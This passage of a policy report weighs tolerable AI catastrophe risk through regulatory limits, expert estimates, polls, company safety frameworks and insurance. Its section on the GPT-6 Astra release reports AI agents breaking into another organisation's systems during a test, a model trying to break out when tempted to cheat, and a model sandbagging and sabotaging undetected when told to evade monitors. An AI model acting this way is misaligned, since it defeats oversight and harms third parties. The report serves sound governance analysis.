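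Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, note that researchers can learn what risks a society accepts either by asking people or by analysing recorded statistics. Starr used statistics, which show what people put up with, and this may differ from what they would agree to. For example, a family living beside a power station may not know the odds, or may be unable to afford to move. The method also needs a long record of deaths, which does not exist for AI catastrophes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) revisits Starr's work to argue that AI safety frameworks fail to address his question of how safe is safe enough.

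### Limits that safety regulators set

Some regulators answer that question with numbers. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, developed its approach in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE divides risks into three regions according to an individual's yearly chance of death:

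- Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, the risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP.

A worker, who has at least chosen the job and is paid for it, may therefore face ten times as much risk as a neighbour, a much smaller gap than Starr's factor of 1,000.

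ALARP requires an operator to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. In the opening example, a safeguard that halved the danger would prevent 2.5 expected deaths a year, worth $25 million at $10 million a death. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the developer to spend up to $25 million a year on it. HSE sets no single multiple for "grossly disproportionate", but if the multiple were three, the developer would have to spend up to $75 million a year.

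The calculation counts harm to everyone, so the operator's assets do not affect it. Under ALARP, the developer in the previous section would have to install the $400 million safeguard it skipped, because the safeguard prevents more harm than it costs.

However, limits on individual risk can miss a catastrophe. If the 5,000 victims could be anyone in a country of 340 million, each person's yearly chance of dying is about 1 in 70 million, far inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. Regulators therefore also look at societal risk, which is the chance of one event killing many people. HSE's guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years at a single major industrial site. The developer's disaster is five times as likely as that threshold and would kill 100 times as many people.

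HSE wrote this criterion for industrial sites, so applying it to an AI model is only an analogy. The criterion is also not an automatic shutdown rule. HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. Safety consultants Burnup and Smith say HSE's document defines the individual limits clearly but gives only guidance on societal risk.

Not everyone at risk consented to these numbers either. Parliament gave HSE its powers, and HSE consulted the public on its draft, drawing just over 150 responses. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* also tells decision makers to take explicit steps to involve the public. This is a weak form of consent, but the people who set the limit were answerable to voters and did not own the plants.

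### Comparing these limits with a 10% chance of extinction

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years, as McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying this way equals the chance of extinction. If the total chance over n years is P, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is

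1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10% risk over ten years comes to 1.05% a year, about 100 times HSE's annual limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

| Chance of extinction | Period | Yearly chance for each person | Multiple of HSE's 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | About 280 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | About 105 |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% | About 35 |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.11% | About 11 |
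| 0.1% | 10 years | 0.01% | 1 |

The ten-year risk would be within the limit only if Hubinger's figure were at least 100 times too high. Spreading the risk evenly over the ten years is a simplification. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger thinks the risks from current models are low and that the 10% applies without proper safeguards. If he is right, the yearly risk may be under the limit today and several hundred times over it later in the decade.

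The comparison is also generous to the developers because it uses only the individual limit. A 1.05% yearly chance of extinction means about 86 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year. If HSE's societal criterion allowed the same number of expected deaths a year for disasters of every size, the limit for one that killed 8.2 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year.

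The physicist Adrian Kent arrived at an even stricter figure in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written after physicists had tried to bound the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. He started from British radiation policy, which does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. A yearly risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ of killing everyone gives roughly the same number of expected deaths. Kent thought the acceptable risk should be far lower than that, since losing everyone is worse than losing the same number of people in scattered accidents.

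### Why a stated belief differs from a measured frequency

Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate from the previous section is harder to place in the table. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. The proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a collapse that most people survive, and the quoted wording includes no deadline.

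The bigger difference is that estimates of AI extinction have no record of past cases to draw on. The operator of a chemical plant can use thousands of records to estimate how often a type of valve leaks, though it still has to model how leaks would combine into a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who puts the chance of AI extinction at 10–20%, calls such estimates "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Gold (2026) complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a figure from a prominent researcher sounds like expert measurement, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

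The guesses vary widely, which supports Gold. Axios reports a guess of 99.99% from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the views of Yann LeCun, another pioneer, to a scenario below 0.01%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. Ignorance may make people complacent, or worried people may be more likely to read safety research.

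Still, a guess can matter morally even if it is poor evidence about the world. If a plant manager told an inspector that his plant had a 10% chance of killing the town within a decade, he could hardly defend himself by adding that the figure was only a hunch. By his own estimate, he would be imposing a risk far above the limit, and the inspector would want him to justify running the plant.

The same example shows why a regulator couldn't rely on what developers believe. The owner of an identical plant may sincerely estimate the risk at one in a million. A rule based on owners' beliefs would close the worried owner's plant but license the complacent owner's.

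Amodei and others could also reply that if their company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. The relevant figure would then be how much one company changes the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% with Anthropic in the race and 12% without it, taking part would save lives on average. But both figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on the small gap between them.

### How large a benefit could justify the odds

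HSE's limits may be too strict for a technology that could cure diseases and make everyone richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what chance of extinction a benevolent social planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. A simplified version of the question needs only one formula. Let V₀ be the value of people's lives without advanced AI and V₁ their value with it, and count extinction as zero. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)V₁ is at least V₀, so the highest tolerable chance is

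p = 1 − V₀/V₁.

By this formula, a 10% chance of extinction is worth taking if AI would make lives at least 11% better. The formula assumes that the only alternative is never to build the technology, so this condition may be harder to meet than it looks.

Suppose AI would make each year of life 50% better for someone with 40 years left. If it arrives now and goes well, those years are worth 60 ordinary ones, so this person should accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction rather than go without AI. If a ten-year delay would make the technology safe, waiting is worth 10 + (30 × 1.5), or 55 ordinary years, and the tolerable chance of extinction from proceeding now falls to about 8%. For someone with only ten years left, it stays at one in three, because they would not live to see the safer version.

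People of different ages could therefore reasonably want different things, even if they agreed on every fact and cared only about themselves. A planner has to weigh their interests against each other, and a company that releases the model has in effect done the same.

### What surveys have asked

Few surveys, if any, have asked a representative sample what probability of an AI catastrophe they would tolerate. Most ask how likely people think a disaster is, or whether they want development to slow down.

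The polling firm Public First surveyed just over 2,000 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could, according to Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). About 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to pause development.

In the same poll, 43% said they would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep its lead. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported these figures in Chinese in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026).

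Nine months earlier, a slightly different question had produced a much larger majority. In a Fox News survey of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The samples and dates differ, but the Politico question included a downside of caution, and the careful option in the Fox question did not. Support for caution probably depends a good deal on whether the question includes a downside.

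Some polls ask about something close to a safety standard but set no numerical limit on risk. The campaign group Demand Progress's *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% of 2,000 adults thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, while 12% disagreed. The question did not define "safe", so a respondent may have taken it to mean as safe as a car or free of any danger.

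Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) bears more directly on authority. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the results. After reading a description of AI that far exceeds human ability, 64% said that it should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controllable. When asked who should decide, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies, with technology companies fourth. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, though this was presumably a small subgroup.

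People's estimates of the risk are also a poor guide to how much they care about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Some respondents may have answered a strange question without much thought, and others may believe the danger is real but feel unable to do anything about it.

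Surveys of experts have a similar gap. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer to asking how much risk is tolerable. Of 475 members, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level general intelligence, but the survey did not define "acceptable".

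The website *Should we build ASI* does specify the risk, asking visitors to imagine a global vote on building a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Its respondents are self-selected, so the results can't be generalized to the wider public. The question also leaves out the option of waiting, which made a large difference in the calculation above.

### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

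Several researchers want developers to adopt explicit risk limits anyway. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point to aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. Companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards.

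The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to compare them with a limit. Operating experience alone can't provide good enough estimates. If a system runs for n years without a disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

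Aircraft engineers can estimate the rate of very rare failures without billions of flight-hours of data, by measuring how often individual parts fail and multiplying the rates. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This works because the parts fail at steady rates and one failure doesn't cause the other. The calculation doesn't carry over to a person trying to get a weapon recipe out of a model with two filters, because they will look for one trick that defeats both.

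A developer can still break the estimate into steps. The one-in-a-thousand figure in the opening example might come from a 10% chance each year that a capable group tries, a 10% chance that the safeguards fail and a 10% chance that the attack then works. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true chance could be from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The three errors would rarely all go in the same direction, so the likely range is narrower, but HSE's line of 1 in 5,000 falls well inside it.

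In response, Koessler and colleagues propose that companies set limits on risk and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but base most decisions on the thresholds until the risk estimates improve. This keeps the reasoning visible without making a release depend on an unreliable estimate. The risk limit still affects decisions, because a company that tolerates one expected death a year should set lower capability thresholds than one that tolerates a hundred.

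Some developers instead measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for choosing inconsistent baselines. Judging each model by its marginal risk can also let the total risk grow unnoticed. If ten companies each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of disaster, each may call its contribution negligible, but together they add about 1 in 1,000.

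Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits, which fits the argument from authority. Involving a regulator also helps with uncertain estimates. HSE's approach can tolerate rough estimates partly because operators of major hazard sites have to submit their safety case to an inspector who can challenge it. A developer that chooses the limit, makes the estimate and approves the release could sincerely believe the 1 in 27,000 figure in the example above and go ahead with the release.

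## Company safety frameworks and who signs off on remaining risk

Most frontier developers choose their own limits, make their own estimates and approve their own releases. The largest have published documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe how they do this. In a typical framework, the developer sets capability thresholds for dangers such as help with designing pathogens, and specifies who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. That person or group accepts the remaining risk.

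### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic bases its decisions on a document called a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, sets out the procedure:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the danger and write the report. For each threat they describe the risk left after safeguards, and they explain whether the benefits justify it.
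2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release.
4. They share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

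Anthropic's board and the Trust normally learn of a decision that two executives have already made. The board can replace the chief executive, but the policy gives it no routine vote on the risk itself. However, if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to the danger rivals' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

The public gets a redacted version, with a note of each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

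Anthropic must also find an outside reviewer when a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves the choice. But the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment, so the comments may arrive after the executives have decided. Critical comments could embarrass the company, but the reviewer has no power to block its decision.

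### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model must meet that standard during development as well. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California law sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe, which a disaster that killed 200 people would meet.

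OpenAI staff test the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the framework explicitly includes accepting residual risk in that role. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Google DeepMind relies on committees to sign off on remaining risk. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff who find that a model has reached a critical capability level must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. An internal governance council must judge the argument adequate before the model's general release. The framework lists several councils that may review these decisions, but it does not name an individual who is accountable for the outcome.

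Under its February 2025 framework, Meta starts from particular catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable them. Senior decision-makers review the assessment. If the risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it, the company stops development. If the risk is high, the company does not release the model.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose numbers. Its August 2025 framework allowed release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. That is clearer than "sufficiently minimize", but it limits a test score, and the chance of a disaster could be almost anything. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

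### How the US military accepts risk

The armed forces have been approving dangerous equipment for much longer. Under MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is, and a table converts the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. The department's acquisition rules let the programme manager accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the executive who supervises a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

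The standard also requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative usually comes from the command responsible for the people who will operate the equipment or be exposed to it, and must be of equal rank to the official accepting the risk. For example, a programme office that wants to fly an aircraft with a faulty ejection seat needs agreement from someone who answers for the pilots.

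The developer in the opening example would have a high risk under this system. The standard puts any accident that could kill someone in its worst severity category, and a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as "occasional" on its suggested scale.

| | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who else must agree or can overrule | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must agree if the case relies heavily on rivals' risk | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
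| OpenAI | Internal staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Board can reverse the decision | System card, a safety document published at release |
| Google DeepMind | Internal staff | An internal governance council | The framework names nobody | Model card, with a fuller safety report for some models |
| US military | The programme's engineers | An official whose rank rises with the risk | User representative must agree to serious and high risks | Usually nothing, though the government keeps the record |

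Copying the military's practice of passing risk decisions up the ranks would change little at an AI developer, because the chief executive already decides. In the military, the practice takes the decision away from the manager whose schedule depends on it, but a developer's chief executive often has more to gain from a release than anyone else.

Among these frameworks, Anthropic's rule on marginal risk comes closest to requiring higher-level approval for larger risks, but whether it applies depends on the kind of argument the company makes, regardless of the size of the danger. If Anthropic thought a very large risk was worth taking for the medical benefits alone, the policy would require only the two executives' approval.

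The people who would be harmed have no representative in any of the companies' procedures. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, since its purpose is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit, but the public doesn't choose the trustees and can't remove them. Civilians who live near a military test range have no representative in the military system either, but they vote for the government that appoints the official. That gives the official some of the authority that a private executive lacks.

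### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter requires a developer to write down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, mostly defined by what a model can do, and the developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

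The developer must also assign someone to manage each risk and someone else to monitor it, and the board or a similar body must oversee the whole process. By the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders had any input. Developers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

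The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. But the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, order a provider to restrict or recall a model, and, from August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public body can therefore challenge a company's reasons after release, although the public sees at most a summary of them.

California's SB 53 does not say which person must accept the remaining risk from a frontier model. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, and how its internal governance ensures these steps are followed. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' role. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services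 regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Companies have begun writing separate documents for these rules. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to match its practices to both sets of requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions outside its main policy, because that policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to humanity's existence.

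Because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a strict promise carries more risk of a fine than a vague one. The fines are small, so this probably has only a small effect on how developers write their frameworks. Still, Anthropic's policy describes the targets in its safety roadmap as "public goals" and explicitly not as hard commitments.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

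According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI), Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that commitment with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not commit to doing alone.

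Anthropic's reason is the race in Trout's model. It argues that if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises, in two situations, to delay a model that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

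The most likely situation is in between, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. In that case, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay, though the company could still choose to and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model posing "critical risk" under OpenAI's April 2025 framework if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. To relax its safeguards in this way, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

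A company can easily have stronger safeguards than a careless rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of serious attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective. Whether this raised overall risk would depend on how many attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, which OpenAI would have to estimate itself.

Google DeepMind has also written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Each company's caution therefore depends partly on what the others do, which none of them can easily verify. These clauses at least make public a consideration that would probably influence executives anyway.

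### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a Critical model for the first time in September 2026. Its documents let an outsider follow the decision almost week by week.

During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another organisation's computer systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the AI company involved. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a different model it was still developing.

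OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company still had its largest planned training run on hold while it isolated its research systems from the internet and extended its monitoring. The monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, so safeguards can require substantial resources even when a company has decided to go ahead.

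OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating describes what the model can do, not how risky it is once safeguards are in place, so OpenAI could still conclude in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

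The published evidence for the safeguards is detailed. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of tests that tempted the models to cheat, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added software that screens requests, limited access to the strongest cyber features, and monitored the model's reasoning for signs of unauthorised action.

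However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

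It is hard to tell from OpenAI's two September posts how it weighed all this. They give no probability of severe harm and no level at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model. Both use "we" throughout, so a reader can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group was unanimous, what it recommended or whether the chief executive followed its advice. The framework shows who should have decided, and the posts show that the company delayed some work and then went ahead. Neither post cites a rival's model as a reason.

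OpenAI also decided when its own rules applied. Its April 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified sufficient safeguards. In August, when it could not rule out the Critical rating but had not yet assigned it, OpenAI continued training on a smaller scale. By the time it assigned the rating, it was ready to describe the safeguards such a model needed and declare that Astra had them. OpenAI may well have been right, but no outsider had to agree with its rating or its assessment of the safeguards before release.

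A sign-off can also go out of date when a company uses the model in a new product. OpenAI (2026) noted on 29 September that it had added a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the model's system card. An agent that runs continuously gives the model more chances to do harm than a chatbot that waits for questions, so the company has to assess the risk again unless its first assessment allowed for such products.

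### Anthropic's delayed training run

Releasing Astra meant reducing a risk and accepting what remained. Almost three months later, Anthropic came closer to avoiding a risk when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the run would start in January at the earliest, not November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He attributed the delay of at least six weeks to a "higher standard of safety", cited no particular incident, and promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

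*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time to move more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to dozens who had moved earlier. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time.

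A delay avoids the risk only while it lasts. In the earlier example, the developer's model causes $1 billion of expected harm a year. Releasing it six weeks late and changing nothing else prevents about $115 million of that harm, once. Using those weeks to install the safeguard that halves the danger prevents $500 million every year the model is in use. Most of the value of Anthropic's delay therefore depends on what its reassigned staff achieve.

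Amodei (2026) does not want to avoid the risk altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

Competition seems to limit how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Trout's account of the race would predict this gap. He calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

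Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company that was the subject of rumours about a code-breaking breakthrough, but it counts slightly against the idea that shareholders will always force a developer to hurry.

The delay is better evidence that a developer can decide to wait than any framework is. But the reports describe an announcement by the chief executive, Amodei, and do not link the delay to a rule in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He could presumably have chosen to train in November under the same policy.

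### Checks on whether companies follow their frameworks

In a review of its own compliance after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) listed four shortcomings, including a set of tests that it finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but a rule does not bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite it after missing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

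Outsiders have mostly scored what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also considers how companies behave, and no company earned better than a C+ in 2025. A low score on a framework shows that it is vague or incomplete, but a company could score well and still not follow its framework.

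An accusation in February 2026 came closer to testing compliance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI disputed that reading of its own framework, saying it had complied because the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

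Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research could cause a similar argument. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models at some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. This estimate can't be compared directly with the threshold, because it uses a different baseline and covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and its decision affects whether it needs an outside review and whether its promises about competitors apply.

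The company has also promised to commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received the Risk Report and the internal criticism before signing, but would not judge whether signing was a mistake.

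## Insurance policies, exclusions and the money available to pay

A reviewer who checks whether a chief executive followed the right procedure loses nothing if the decision was a mistake, but an insurer that covered the developer could lose billions and would need to assess the risk itself before agreeing. Many insurers are backing away from covering AI. Their reasons, and the size of their reserves, help to show how much of a catastrophe's cost a developer could transfer to them.

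### Berliner's tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a type of risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) uses nine criteria, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six. An insurer can often make up for a weakness on one criterion by setting a low limit or charging a high price, so insurability is a matter of degree. The opening example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that someone uses a model to kill 5,000 people, does reasonably well on randomness but badly on most of the other criteria.

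Randomness means the loss must be an accident from the policyholder's point of view. A fire insurer pays a building's owner after arson because the owner didn't choose the fire. By the same reasoning, a weapon attack by a stranger is an accident for the developer. However, the developer chooses how strong its safeguards are, and attackers look for whatever the safeguards miss. Leung and colleagues think some weaknesses call for better controls before anyone considers insurance. For example, an AI agent that can read private data, receive text from untrusted sources and send messages is open to data theft by design, and the obvious remedy is to remove one of those abilities.

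An insurer also needs to estimate how often losses will happen and what they will cost. No record exists for AI catastrophes, and the step-by-step estimate in the section on moral arguments could have been anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. Even everyday AI losses have no stable average. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada's invented refund policy, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over copyright. An average would be of little use to an insurer, partly because these cases have so little in common.

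An insurer must be able to survive the largest loss it could face. For any single customer, it can always meet this condition by setting a low enough policy limit, but the developer or its victims then bear the rest of the loss.

Insurers also worry that a developer knows more than they do about its own test results and near misses. Besides moral hazard, this can lead to adverse selection, in which the developers with the most to hide are the keenest to buy cover. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't evaluate the strongest models because developers restrict access to them. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer could put its own staff inside each one, which it couldn't do with thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI.

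The insurer and the company must both accept the premium, and few companies would pay $2.5 billion a year to insure the whole $50 billion cost in the first section's calculation.

Berliner's social and legal criteria are that public policy and the law allow the cover. They are less of an obstacle here, although many jurisdictions forbid insuring a company for its own deliberate wrongdoing.

Jia and colleagues rated generative AI on all nine criteria and warned that the ratings were subjective. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of the nine outright and struggled on five more. CSIS gives two different lists of the three failures. Both include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but one adds loss frequency and the other the average loss. The ratings cover the risks to businesses of using generative AI, most of which are far smaller than a catastrophe.

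### How one flaw can reach thousands of policyholders

The remaining criterion is independence, which AI's market structure makes unusually hard to meet. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that use AI to answer their customers. Like the warehouses in the first section, each firm has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, here caused by an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year and rarely much more.

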